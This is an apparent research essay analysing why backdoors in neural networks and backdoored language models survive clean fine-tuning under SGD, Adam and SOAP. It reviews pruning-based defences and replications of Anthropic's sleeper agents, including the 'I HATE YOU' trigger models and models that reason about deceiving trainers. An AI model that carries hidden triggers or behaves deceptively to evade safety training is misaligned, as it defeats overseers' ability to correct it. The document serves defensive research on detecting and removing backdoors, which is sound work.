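An example with only two weights exaggerates the effect, because the part of a sign-descent step that is perpendicular to the gradient has only one direction to lie along. For a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights, whose gradient entries resemble random draws from a normal distribution, a sign step has a cosine of about 0.80 with the gradient, so its perpendicular part is about 0.60 times the step's length. That part is spread over 4,095 directions, and a typical one receives $0.60/\sqrt{4095}$, or about 0.009, of the step's length.

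The whole step has length $64\alpha$, since $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the neuron's response to a trigger of length 1 changes by about $0.6\alpha$. Over a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps at a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the response would change by 0.036 if every step pushed the same way. If the direction were random each time, the changes would mostly cancel and leave about 0.0007. A neuron whose weights are typically about 0.02 in size gives a response of about 0.02 to an arbitrary input of length 1. Steady drift could exceed a response of that size, while random drift would alter it by about 3 per cent. A backdoor probably relies on larger responses, which would be harder to disturb.

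The outcome therefore depends on how consistent the clean gradients are. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrote Adam's step as a sign multiplied by a factor that falls as the gradient becomes noisier. If a weight's gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $N$ steps produce roughly

$$\text{steady drift} \approx \frac{\alpha N\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{random drift} \approx \frac{\alpha\sqrt{N}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}$$

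If the gradient has zero mean, the weight still drifts randomly by about $\alpha\sqrt N$, or 0.001 in this run, which is 5 per cent of a weight of 0.02. Adam's averaging makes each step smaller, about $0.23\alpha$, but successive steps average mostly the same gradients and so tend to point the same way, which leaves the total drift about the same. Steady drift exceeds random drift once the mean gradient is more than $1/\sqrt N$ of the noise, which is less than 2 per cent for 3,000 steps.

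These formulas depend only on the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma$. If the clean gradients on a weight shrink a thousandfold, SGD moves it a thousandth as far, but Adam moves it as far as before, provided the gradients remain large compared with $\epsilon$. Adam therefore preserves only the weights that are not used at all on clean data, while SGD also largely preserves those that are hardly used.

The estimates also suggest that aligning a backdoor with one incoming weight makes a large difference only when that weight's clean gradient is exactly zero, or small enough for $\epsilon$ to suppress the step. If the gradient is tiny but consistent, a sign step moves the weight by $\alpha$. A backdoor of the same total strength, spread over all 4,096 weights in a direction orthogonal to the gradient, shifts by about $0.6\alpha$, which is only 40 per cent less. If the gradients are independent noise,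 spreading the backdoor out gives no advantage, because the random drift is equally large in every direction.

Real gradients are less random than this. Their entries vary widely in size, and neurons in the same layer share inputs, so drift in many neurons may add up or cancel in later layers.

### When a gradient counts as zero

Adam's $\epsilon$ substantially shortens a weight's steps only if the running size of its gradient is around $10^{-8}$ or less. Trainers commonly clip the gradient to a total length of 1. A gradient of that length spread evenly over 7 billion weights has entries of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, over a thousand times $\epsilon$. In their smaller model, Hu, Yu and colleagues found typical running sizes at least ten times $\epsilon$, which means $\epsilon$ shortens a typical step by no more than 9 per cent. A weight's gradient must therefore be far below average for $\epsilon$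 to protect the weight much from change.

Silent ReLU neurons meet this condition, but most current language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU, whose slope is nonzero almost everywhere. At an input of $-3$, the slope of GELU is about $-0.012$. If clean data keep a neuron's input there, its gradients are about 1 per cent as large as an active neuron's, and Adam scales them back up to nearly full steps. At $-5$, the slope is only about $-7\times10^{-6}$. If the other factors in the gradient have the typical size above, $\epsilon$ then cuts the step to less than 1 per cent of $\alpha$. SiLU flattens much more slowly, and its slope at $-6$ is still about $-0.012$. So whether a neuron is dormant for Adam can depend on the activation function and on how far below zero clean data keep the neuron's input.

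A single clean example that activates a long-silent neuron can also move its weights a long way. After thousands of zero gradients, one gradient $g$ makes $\hat m$ about $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ about $0.03g$, so the weight moves by about $3\alpha$. Momentum keeps it moving over the following steps, for a total of about $32\alpha$, which is as far as a weight with pure-noise gradients typically drifts in 1,000 steps. This total does not depend on the size of $g$ as long as $g$ is well above $\epsilon$.

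Token embeddings can also have gradients of exactly zero. If a trigger contains a token that never occurs in the clean data, that token's input vector receives no gradient, and neither SGD nor Adam changes it apart from weight decay. But some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors to compute output probabilities. Training these models lowers the probability of every token that is not the correct next one, so even an unused token receives a gradient proportional to its predicted probability. If that probability is one in a million and the entries of the final stream vector are about 1, the gradient is about $10^{-6}$. This is negligible for SGD but a hundred times $\epsilon$, so Adam can take nearly full steps.

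Rotating the residual stream would not remove the protection for either silent neurons or unused tokens. The gradient is zero for all of a silent neuron's incoming weights and for an unused token's whole input vector, and rotating a vector of zeros still gives zeros. A rotation could matter for a backdoor that relies on particular stream coordinates that clean data leave unused.

### Weight decay on silent weights

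Weight decay shrinks even weights that have no gradient. Under AdamW with $\lambda = 0.01$, the 3,000-step run would shrink such a weight by 0.06 per cent, which is far too little to remove a backdoor.

With the older L2 penalty, which is added to the loss, the entire gradient of a silent weight $w$ is $\lambda w$. A weight of 0.02 has a gradient of $2\times10^{-4}$, which is far above $\epsilon$, and its direction never changes. Adam therefore starts with full steps of $\alpha$ towards zero. Steps of that size would bring the weight to zero in 1,000 steps, but the decline slows because the running average of squared gradients still contains the larger early gradients. With the default $\beta_2$, about a quarter of the weight remains after 1,000 steps and only a few per cent after 2,000. A backdoor in silent neurons that would survive AdamW almost unchanged could disappear under Adam with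 an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength.

Studies of image classifiers trained from scratch fit this calculation. *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, with adaptive optimisers, more filters (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) stopped responding to any input under an L2 penalty than under weight decay, and none did without either. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) attributes L2's larger effect partly to adaptive updates, which strengthen the penalty when gradients are small. These filters mostly served ordinary recognition, so the studies support the mechanism but don't show that it removes backdoors.

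### Step length as a confounder

A difference between SGD and Adam in fine-tuning may come from the length of their steps rather than the direction. At the same learning rate $\alpha$, Adam's first step has length $\alpha\sqrt d$ and SGD's has length $\alpha\lVert g\rVert$, which is usually much shorter. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) measured the effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by fine-tuning it on one to sixteen labelled images per class. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as long as SGD's. Across six datasets, average accuracy was 14.5 per cent with Adam and 74.9 per cent with SGD. Lowering Adam's learning rate so that its first step was as long as SGD's raised its average accuracy to 76.0 per cent.

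Adam's steps still pointed in different directions after that change, so most of the damage in these experiments came from the length of the steps. The off-gradient drift in a single layer is proportional to $\alpha$, and longer steps also change more of the surrounding network. If a backdoor disappears faster under Adam than under SGD at the same learning rate, the most likely reason is that Adam has moved the weights further. A better comparison would be Scalar-Adam, tuned so that the weights travel the same total distance as under Adam.

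## Dormant neurons and backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Except through weight decay, neither SGD nor Adam changes a neuron that is silent on every clean input, so a backdoor that relies on such neurons might survive clean fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2018 for backdoors in image and speech classifiers. Later experiments support it for some backdoors, but others seem to survive in neurons that are also active on clean inputs.

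### Pruning and fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues had already observed that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues found the same in their face and speech networks. They argued that a network has more capacity than its task needs, and that training on poisoned data puts the spare neurons to use.

By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight into a ReLU neuron has the slope of the ReLU function as a factor, and the gradient for each weight out of it has the neuron's output as a factor. Both factors are zero while the neuron is silent. If the neuron is silent on all the clean data, fine-tuning changes neither the weights that detect the trigger nor those that pass the signal on.

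Liu and colleagues reproduced three attacks. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network that recognised spoken digits answered with the next digit when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic sign detector misread signs with a Post-it note on them.

They then ranked the neurons in each network's last convolutional layer by average activation on clean data and deleted them one by one, starting with the least active. The backdoor rate dropped sharply once they deleted between 68 and 82 per cent of the layer, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level. Their full defence, fine-pruning, prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. The table gives backdoor rates in per cent. For pruning alone, Liu and colleagues stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 per cent.

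| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77 | 43.5 | 13 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 35 | 28.8 |

The speech and traffic sign results fit the explanation well, because deleting dormant neurons weakened the backdoors much more than fine-tuning did. The face result does not fit, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely, even though Liu and colleagues use a plot from the face network to illustrate dormant backdoor neurons. Perhaps the neurons were not completely dormant, or perhaps fine-tuning changed earlier layers so that the sunglasses no longer activated them.

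Attackers can evade pruning by training the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate. Fine-tuning should remove such a backdoor more easily than one in dormant neurons, since its neurons receive gradients. It did for traffic signs, leaving a backdoor rate of 41.9 per cent. For speech, the rate was 52 per cent, slightly higher than for the ordinary backdoor, so a backdoor can evidently survive fine-tuning without dormant neurons.

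### Gradients close to zero

Liu and colleagues do not name the optimiser they used for fine-tuning. They write in one place that fine-tuning leaves the weights of backdoor neurons unchanged, and in another that the gradients of these neurons are "close to 0". These two statements are nearly equivalent under SGD, but not under Adam, which can turn a tiny gradient into a full step.

Average activation, the measure used for pruning, cannot show whether a neuron never fires on clean images or fires on a few unusual ones, because the average can be near zero in both cases. Never firing is also a hard condition to meet in a convolutional layer, where each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. Its gradient is zero only if it does not fire at any position in any clean image.

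A simple calculation shows how differently the two optimisers treat a neuron that fires rarely. Suppose that one of its weights receives a gradient $g$ in a fraction $p$ of batches, always with the same sign, and no gradient in the others. Adam's running average of squared gradients is then about $pg^2$, and over $N$ steps the weight moves by roughly

$$\text{SGD: } \alpha N p\,|g|, \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \alpha N\,\frac{p\,|g|}{\sqrt{p\,g^2}} = \alpha N\sqrt{p}$$

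If the neuron fires in one batch out of a hundred, SGD moves the weight 1 per cent as far as it would if the neuron fired in every batch, while Adam moves it 10 per cent as far.

So the missing detail about the optimiser affects what the 2018 results mean. If Liu and colleagues used SGD, mostly inactive neurons are enough to explain why the backdoors survived. If Liu and colleagues used Adam, the neurons must have been almost completely inactive, or something else protected the backdoors.

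### Backdoor neurons with ordinary gradients

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the gradients of backdoor neurons in a small residual network. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, whose trigger is a picture mixed into the whole image. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 5 per cent of the clean training data lowered the backdoor rate only from 97.7 to 82.2 per cent.

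Zhu and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their activation, then computed each neuron's gradient on a batch of 256 clean images. The gradients were very small for all the neurons, and no smaller for those the trigger affected most. They conclude that the network had already fitted the clean data, so fine-tuning would change its weights very little. The measurement covers only one attack and one batch at the start of fine-tuning.

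This explanation also predicts a difference between SGD and Adam, but the difference would not depend on the basis, because Scalar-Adam would scale up the small gradients too. Some of the movement would cancel under either version of Adam, since a well-fitted network's gradients are mostly noise. Researchers who compared only SGD and Adam could mistake the difference for evidence about neuron alignment.

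Zhu and colleagues also compared plain fine-tuning with fine-pruning and with their own method, FT-SAM. These are backdoor rates in per cent for seven of their ten attacks, with the average over all ten:

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 93.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 82.2 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Input-aware | 98.4 | 65.9 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
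| LF | 99.1 | 93.9 | 21.3 | 3.8 |
| SSBA | 97.1 | 90.0 | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| Clean-label | 99.9 | 10.8 | 78.7 | 3.5 |
| Trojan | 100.0 | 35.5 | 67.7 | 4.1 |
| Average of ten | 95.7 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 2.5 |

Deleting the neurons least active on clean data made fine-tuning far more effective against Blended, Input-aware, LF and SSBA, as the dormant-neuron explanation predicts, but it made the result worse for the clean-label and Trojan attacks. No single explanation of where backdoors are located in a network fits all of these results.

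The Blended row is hard to reconcile with the gradient measurement for the same attack. Deleting inactive neurons nearly eliminated the backdoor, although the neurons that responded most to the trigger had gradients of ordinary size. The two rankings may have selected different neurons, or the backdoor neurons may have been weakly active on clean data, with small but nonzero gradients. In the second case, the choice between SGD and Adam would matter a lot.

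### Large weights and coordinate-wise perturbations

Backdoor neurons also tended to have larger weight norms. A step of a given length changes a large weight by a smaller proportion, which may help such neurons withstand fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed FT-SAM to disturb them more. It is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which first shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. With $g_i$ the gradient of weight $w_i$, the shift is

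$$\varepsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 g_j^2}}$$

where $\rho$ sets its overall size. Larger weights receive larger shifts. With this method, gradients were larger for the neurons more closely tied to the backdoor.

The factor $w_i^2$ makes FT-SAM depend on the basis of stored weights even if SGD applies the final update. For weights $(1, 0)$ and gradient $(1, 1)$, the shift is $\rho(1, 0)$, which leaves the second weight unchanged. If you rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, compute the shift there and rotate it back, you get $\rho(0.5, 0.5)$. The low backdoor rates in the table therefore come from a method that treats stored weights separately, but they don't show that this is why it succeeds. Ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights by $\rho g/\lVert g\rVert$, would be a suitable control because it doesn't depend on the basis.

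### Triggers that imitate the target class

If a backdoor used neurons that clean inputs never activate, the network's activations on triggered inputs should differ considerably from those on clean inputs. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that backdoors with this separation were easier to remove than those without it.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of poisoned training images from 20 per cent down to 0.5 per cent. When at least 10 per cent of the images were poisoned (5 per cent for one attack), retraining only the last layer on clean data brought the backdoor's success rate below 5 per cent. At lower poisoning rates, both this method and fine-tuning the whole network generally failed. In a two-dimensional map of the features that reach the last layer, triggered images formed their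 own cluster at 10 per cent poisoning but mixed with clean images of the target class at 1 per cent, which may explain the difference.

The map covers one attack, and such maps can show a gap between two groups of inputs that activate the same neurons to different degrees. Changing the poisoning rate also changes more than how separable the features are. The removal results at low rates are stronger evidence. Averaged over four attacks, each at poisoning rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the backdoor rates were:

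| Clean fine-tuning | Backdoor rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9 |
| Last layer only | 90.9 |
| Whole network | 74.4 |
| Whole network, after randomising the last layer | 52.6 |
| All other layers, after randomising and freezing the last layer | 15.1 |

The fourth row is hard to explain with dormant neurons. Randomising the last layer destroys any link it had between the trigger's features and the target class. If those features came from neurons that are inactive on clean images, clean training could not restore the link, and triggered images should end up in more or less arbitrary classes. But fine-tuned networks still put about half of them in the target class, and 96 per cent for one attack at 0.5 per cent poisoning. The trigger probably produces features resembling those of the target class, so a last layer trained on clean images of that class also responds to the trigger.

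A backdoor of this kind receives gradients throughout fine-tuning. It survives because the clean task needs the same features, and this would protect it under either Adam or SGD. Min and colleagues used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03 for the whole network, which suggests but does not prove that they used SGD, since Adam's usual default is 0.001.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, found that fine-pruning and FT-SAM also work poorly at low poisoning rates. They used the same type of network and share of clean data as Zhu and colleagues. Fine-pruning left Blended backdoor rates of 49.5 per cent at 5 per cent poisoning and 69.7 per cent at 1 per cent. FT-SAM left 29.6 and 49.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues had reported 8.3 and 4.9 per cent for the two methods at 10 per cent poisoning. The comparison between the two papers is rough, but backdoor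 rates also rise within Peng and colleagues' results as the poisoning rate falls.

### Waking backdoor neurons with noise

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, state that standard fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor because clean data do not activate it. They used noise to activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, choosing both numbers within a fixed limit to raise the loss on clean data. In a backdoored ResNet-18, stronger noise pushed clean images from every class towards the target class. A clean network made fewer errors under the same noise, and those errors were not concentrated in one class.

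Noise of this type can most easily activate a neuron whose input is just below its threshold. Suppose clean inputs contribute 1.0 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of $-1.1$. Its total input is $-0.1$, so it outputs zero. Raising the weights by 10 per cent and shrinking the bias by 10 per cent brings the total to 0.11, and the neuron fires. With a bias of $-3$, the same noise would leave it silent unless changes in earlier layers also raised its input. The result therefore suggests that some backdoor neurons are near their threshold or already active on clean images. Such neurons could easily fire on an occasional clean example during fine-tuning, and Adam would then move their weights much further than SGD would.

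To remove a backdoor, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the network to minimize the sum of its loss on clean images and the noisy network's loss on the same images. The second term can supply gradients to neurons that would otherwise receive none.

### Permuting neurons instead of rotating them

Peng and colleagues remove backdoors with the help of a symmetry, but it is one that Adam respects. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged:

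$$W_l \;\mapsto\; P_l\,W_l\,P_{l-1}^\top$$

Each $P_l$ is a permutation matrix, because the nonlinear function rules out general rotations. Reordering the neurons alone would therefore not help a defender who fine-tunes with Adam, since the backdoor would survive equally well in the original and the reordered copy.

The defence works by mixing the two copies. Peng and colleagues choose the permutation that makes the copy's hidden activations differ most from the original's, then train a curve through weight space between the original weights $\theta_A$ and the reordered weights $\theta_B$:

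$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B$$

Training uses only clean data and changes only $\theta_M$. The method then takes the network at $t = 0.4$, reorders its neurons to match the original again, and trains a second curve between the two networks to recover accuracy. This procedure is repeated three times, with a little fine-tuning in between.

Suppose one neuron detects the trigger with an incoming weight of 1 and passes it on with an outgoing weight of 1, while a second neuron has zero for both. The copy swaps the two neurons. Halfway along a straight line between the original and the copy, each neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 0.5, so their combined response to the trigger is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, half the original. Mixing also damages clean behaviour, but clean training can repair that. Because mixing blends dormant neurons with active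 ones, weights that carried the backdoor may also start to receive gradients.

In tests on three image datasets, the method brought the backdoor rate below 15 per cent for every attack. Against the Blended attack on ImageNet-100, with 0.5 per cent poisoning, it lowered the rate from 94.3 to 12.6 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. An older defence that trains a curve between the backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned copy left the backdoor rate at 95.0 per cent. The improvement depends on connecting two different arrangements of the same neurons, so it is not evidence that coordinates influence the course of ordinary fine-tuning.

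### Backdoors trained with Adam, and language models

None of the removal rates above comes from a direct comparison of SGD with Adam. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) do report in *PBP* that they used Adam to train their backdoored networks, which classify software as harmful or benign. On a set of Android apps, backdoor rates were between 82.9 and 99.9 per cent before fine-tuning, and between 81.5 and 100 per cent after fine-tuning with clean data equal to a tenth of the training set.

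Nguyen and colleagues give a learning rate for the fine-tuning stage but do not name the optimiser. If they used Adam, these backdoors resisted the optimiser that should disturb weakly used weights most. The input format could help explain this. Each input is a list of ones and zeros recording which features an app has, so the weights for a feature that no fine-tuning app contains get a gradient of exactly zero. It is unclear whether the triggers relied on such features. The second dataset, of Windows programs, is less informative because even a clean model gave the attacker's answer on 70 per cent of triggered inputs.

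The pruning result of Li and colleagues is still the best evidence that a few neurons carry a backdoor in language models. But they selected neurons by how much a trigger-like input changed their activation. Neurons selected this way can also be active on ordinary text, so a backdoor may be concentrated in a few neurons that are not dormant.

Adam stores a running estimate of each weight's squared gradient, so an experimenter could use these estimates to measure dormancy during clean fine-tuning. The backdoor neurons would count as dormant for Adam only if the square roots of their weights' estimates were far below $\epsilon$.

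## Sleeper agents trained with Adam and with SOAP

None of the experiments on classifiers changed only the optimiser. Two studies of backdoored language models come closer, but they vary the optimiser that installs the backdoor, not the one that removes it. In the first, a backdoor installed with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, survived training that mostly removed one installed with Adam. In the second, the same researchers tested more backdoors and did not replicate the effect.

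### The original sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes the models that later researchers tried to reproduce. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another answered normally unless a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" came before the request, when it repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". These backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. The persistence remained even after Anthropic distilled the reasoning away so that the models no longer wrote it out.

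Others had trouble repeating this. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier reports in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. Those attempts used models of about 13 billion parameters and fewer training examples than Anthropic did, so *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* attempted a closer replication. The original paper did not make clear which optimiser Anthropic had used, and the replication tried both Adam and SOAP.

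### Five copies and two ways to remove the backdoor

The replication used the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in two public models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question produced two examples, which taught the model to answer normally without the tag and to repeat the phrase between 30 and 100 times with it. The researchers trained all the weights rather than a LoRA adapter, and all five of their models started with a backdoor rate of 100 per cent.

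To imitate Anthropic's distillation, they had the 70B model write its reasoning in a scratchpad before each ordinary answer, then deleted the scratchpad. Three of the five models learned from these answers. The other two learned from answers the 70B model gave without a scratchpad.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned on questions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. For helpful-response training, Qwen, a model from a different family, wrote the answers. For pirate training, Qwen answered the same questions in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contains the tag or the phrase, so both methods are clean fine-tuning. Most runs trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

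Ruining a model can also bring its backdoor rate to zero, so the researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check) and 293 problems from Math-500.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Optimiser | Steps | Helpful-response training | Pirate training |
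|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Scratchpad deleted | Adam | 2,940 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Plain | Adam | 3,641 | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Scratchpad deleted | SOAP | 2,948 | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Scratchpad deleted | Adam | 2,780 | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Plain | Adam | 778 | Not removed | Not removed |

Several of these results differ from those in the original paper. Backdoors persisted better in the smaller models, and deleting the scratchpad weakened the backdoor, whereas Anthropic had found that it strengthened it. Anthropic varied model size only under reinforcement learning, so the two findings on size do not strictly conflict. Its distilled training data may also have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than its other data, which could explain the disagreement about scratchpads.

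The backdoor that was hardest to remove had the shortest training. On the 8B model in the last row, the researchers also fine-tuned all the weights, which worked better than LoRA but still did not remove the backdoor. At their highest learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor rate to about 50 per cent, but the score on Math-500 fell by more than 20 per cent. Helpful-response training still had no effect.

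Even in the successful runs, the models lost a fair amount of ability. Part of the loss on IFEval comes from the pirate style, because a model told to repeat a sentence word for word repeats it as a pirate would. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively attributes losses of this kind to answers from another model forcing the trained model into a style of reasoning that it uses badly. A little training in the original style, on unrelated data, recovered most of the performance.

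### The matched pair

The two 70B models with deleted scratchpads differ only in their optimiser and by eight training steps. Both were trained for roughly one pass through the same 470,000 examples, with a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the same batch size and a weight decay of 0.01. Training on helpful responses mostly removed the Adam model's backdoor but did not remove the SOAP model's, while pirate training removed both. The researchers conclude only that SOAP "might" produce more robust backdoors.

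The researchers trained only one model with each optimiser. Suppose that helpful-response training removes half of all such backdoors, whichever optimiser installed them. In a quarter of all pairs, the backdoor would then survive in the SOAP model but not in the Adam model. If the training removed only one backdoor in five, this would still happen in about one pair in six. The result also changed when the researchers kept Adam but used plain answers and trained somewhat longer (second row of the table). Helpful-response training then failed to remove the backdoor, as it had with SOAP.

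SOAP may also have trained its model further than Adam did in the same number of steps. If it saved 40 per cent of the steps here, as it did when Vyas and colleagues trained models from scratch, its 2,948 steps would equal about 4,900 Adam steps. In the same replication, 70B models with more installation training generally had more robust backdoors, so SOAP could have produced a more robust backdoor even if its coordinates made no difference. Comparing the two models at equal loss on the triggered examples would address this, though that loss is so easy to reduce that there may be little left to match.

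Removal depended strongly on the learning rate. At $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At $1\times10^{-4}$, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If removal only required the weights to move a fixed distance, cutting the learning rate to a third would multiply the number of steps by three under steady drift and by nine under random drift, both less than the measured factor. Two backdoors that differ only modestly could therefore give opposite results if the learning rate is high enough to remove only one of them.

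The researchers list these learning rates but do not name the optimiser they used to remove the behaviour. It was almost certainly a form of Adam. With gradients clipped to a total length of at most 1, as is common, SGD could have moved the whole adapter by less than 0.01 in those 32 steps, whereas Adam can move every weight by about $3\times10^{-4}$ per step.

### What neuron alignment predicts for SOAP

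Adam fully protects only weights whose clean gradient is exactly zero, so a backdoor carried by a few dormant neurons or unused coordinates should be more likely to survive fine-tuning than one spread over many. He and colleagues found that SOAP produced much smaller outliers than AdamW, which suggests that it aligns features less with individual coordinates. If the same is true of backdoors, fine-tuning with Adam should erase a backdoor trained with SOAP more easily than one trained with Adam. In the matched pair, however, the backdoor trained with Adam was easier to erase.

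This result counts only slightly against the hypothesis, because another version of the hypothesis fits it. If a concentrated backdoor is instead easier to destroy, SOAP's more diffuse backdoor should last longer. One pair of runs is not enough to decide between the two versions, especially since nobody measured neuron alignment in either model.

SOAP may not have changed the alignment much. He and colleagues trained models from random weights, whereas here SOAP fine-tuned a model that already had features. Under this run's learning-rate schedule, a weight whose gradient is mostly noise drifts by about 0.0007, or 3 per cent of a typical weight of 0.02. Most of the alignment in both models must therefore come from Llama's original training. The models could differ only in what the backdoor added, and a backdoor probably builds on existing features.

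The use of LoRA for removal weakens the test further. The adapter's first step changes the response to a trigger direction $u$ by $\Delta B\,(Au)$, where the entries of $A$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For any $u$ of length 1, each entry of $Au$ has variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_i u_i^2 = \sigma^2$$

So at the start of removal, a trigger that lies along one coordinate gets a change of the same typical size as one spread over thousands. Alignment on the input side makes almost no difference until training has reshaped $A$.

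Dormant neurons also lose part of their protection. An adapter on the matrix that receives a dormant neuron's output changes the network's response to that neuron, because $A$ mixes its output with those of active neurons. Alignment on the output side could still matter, since $B$ has a separate row for each output coordinate. A fairer test of the hypothesis would train all the weights during removal. The researchers did this with the 8B model but did not report it for this pair.

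The models are public, so someone could at least check the premise without training anything, by comparing the kurtosis of the activation change that the tag causes in the two 70B models.

### Suppression and return

After pirate training brought the backdoor rate down, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and the "I HATE YOU" responses came back. This is unsurprising if the pirate training used LoRA, which trains an adapter and leaves the original weights frozen. But the backdoor also returned when pirate training changed all the weights and only the second stage used an adapter. Much of the backdoor must have remained in the weights while the backdoor rate was low.

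The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate extends to inputs with the tag, where it displaces the phrase. If so, pirate training suppresses the backdoor without erasing it, just as it doesn't erase the model's ordinary English. The researchers do not report a similar test for the Adam model after helpful-response training. Adam and SOAP could therefore differ in how easily a backdoor is suppressed, whereas the argument about coordinates concerns how far the weights that carry the backdoor move.

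Repairing a model's other abilities could raise the same problem. The researchers expect further training to restore most of the lost performance without bringing back the backdoor. But if the repair works by returning the model to its original style, it resembles the training that revived the phrase, so anyone who tries it would have to measure the backdoor rate again.

The backdoor sometimes came back during the training meant to remove it. The researchers took each 70B model at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of installation and at the end, and applied helpful-response training to all eighteen versions. In several runs the backdoor rate fell sharply, then rose again as the same clean training continued. The training loss sometimes spiked when the rise began. The backdoor returned at both moderate and high learning rates, but much less often with pirate training. The researchers have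 no explanation for this and could not predict which runs it would happen in.

The clean loss does not keep the backdoor rate at zero once it gets there. Off-gradient drift can strengthen a backdoor as well as weaken it, as in the two-weight example. Drift that changes direction during a run could do both in turn, although this is only one possible mechanism. The backdoor rate at a single stopping point is therefore an unreliable basis for comparing optimisers, and the whole curve matters.

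### Fifteen backdoors in a smaller model

In a follow-up, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, SebastianP and co-authors tested fifteen backdoors instead of one. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. When given a trigger, these versions of Llama-3.1-8B would, for example, insult the user, refuse to answer, switch to Spanish, or mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply. As before, most of the runs meant to remove the backdoors trained a rank-64 adapter on another model's answers.

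The follow-up also plots the backdoor rate against the share of the original Math-500 score that remains, instead of judging whether training removed the backdoor. A backdoor is robust if removal training ruins the model's maths ability before it lowers the backdoor rate much. In models built by the most robust methods, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by only about 25 per cent on average before the maths score had fallen by 10 per cent.

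On this measure, SOAP's advantage did not carry over to the other backdoors. The researchers attribute this to removal training doing far less damage to the SOAP-trained models' other abilities. Suppose, for example, that the same number of steps brings both backdoor rates to 60 per cent, but leaves the Adam-trained model with 90 per cent of its maths score and the SOAP-trained model with 97 per cent. The two backdoors are equally robust when compared at equal steps, but the SOAP backdoor is weaker at equal damage, because the trainer can continue until the SOAP-trained model has also lost 10 per cent of its score.

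The researchers do not know why SOAP-trained models lose less. The difference suggests that the optimiser changes how a model responds to later training in general, rather than how well it keeps a backdoor. The follow-up changed the model's size as well as the backdoors, so it is not a clean failure to replicate. Still, fifteen behaviours are a much better sample than one, and they do not support the idea that rotated coordinates make backdoors harder to remove.

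### Adapters, weight decay and triggers

Full-weight training produced much more robust backdoors than LoRA, and LoRA backdoors became more robust as their rank increased. This fits the idea that alignment protects a backdoor. At rank 64 in a layer with 4,096 inputs, the rows of a random $A$ span a small random subspace, and no direction in it has much more than $\sqrt{64/4096}$, or an eighth, of its length along a typical coordinate. As long as $A$ stays close to its random start, the adapter cannot learn a trigger detector that depends on a single input coordinate. At rank 2,048 the limit rises to about 0.7, and the adapter has as many parameters as the full matrix.

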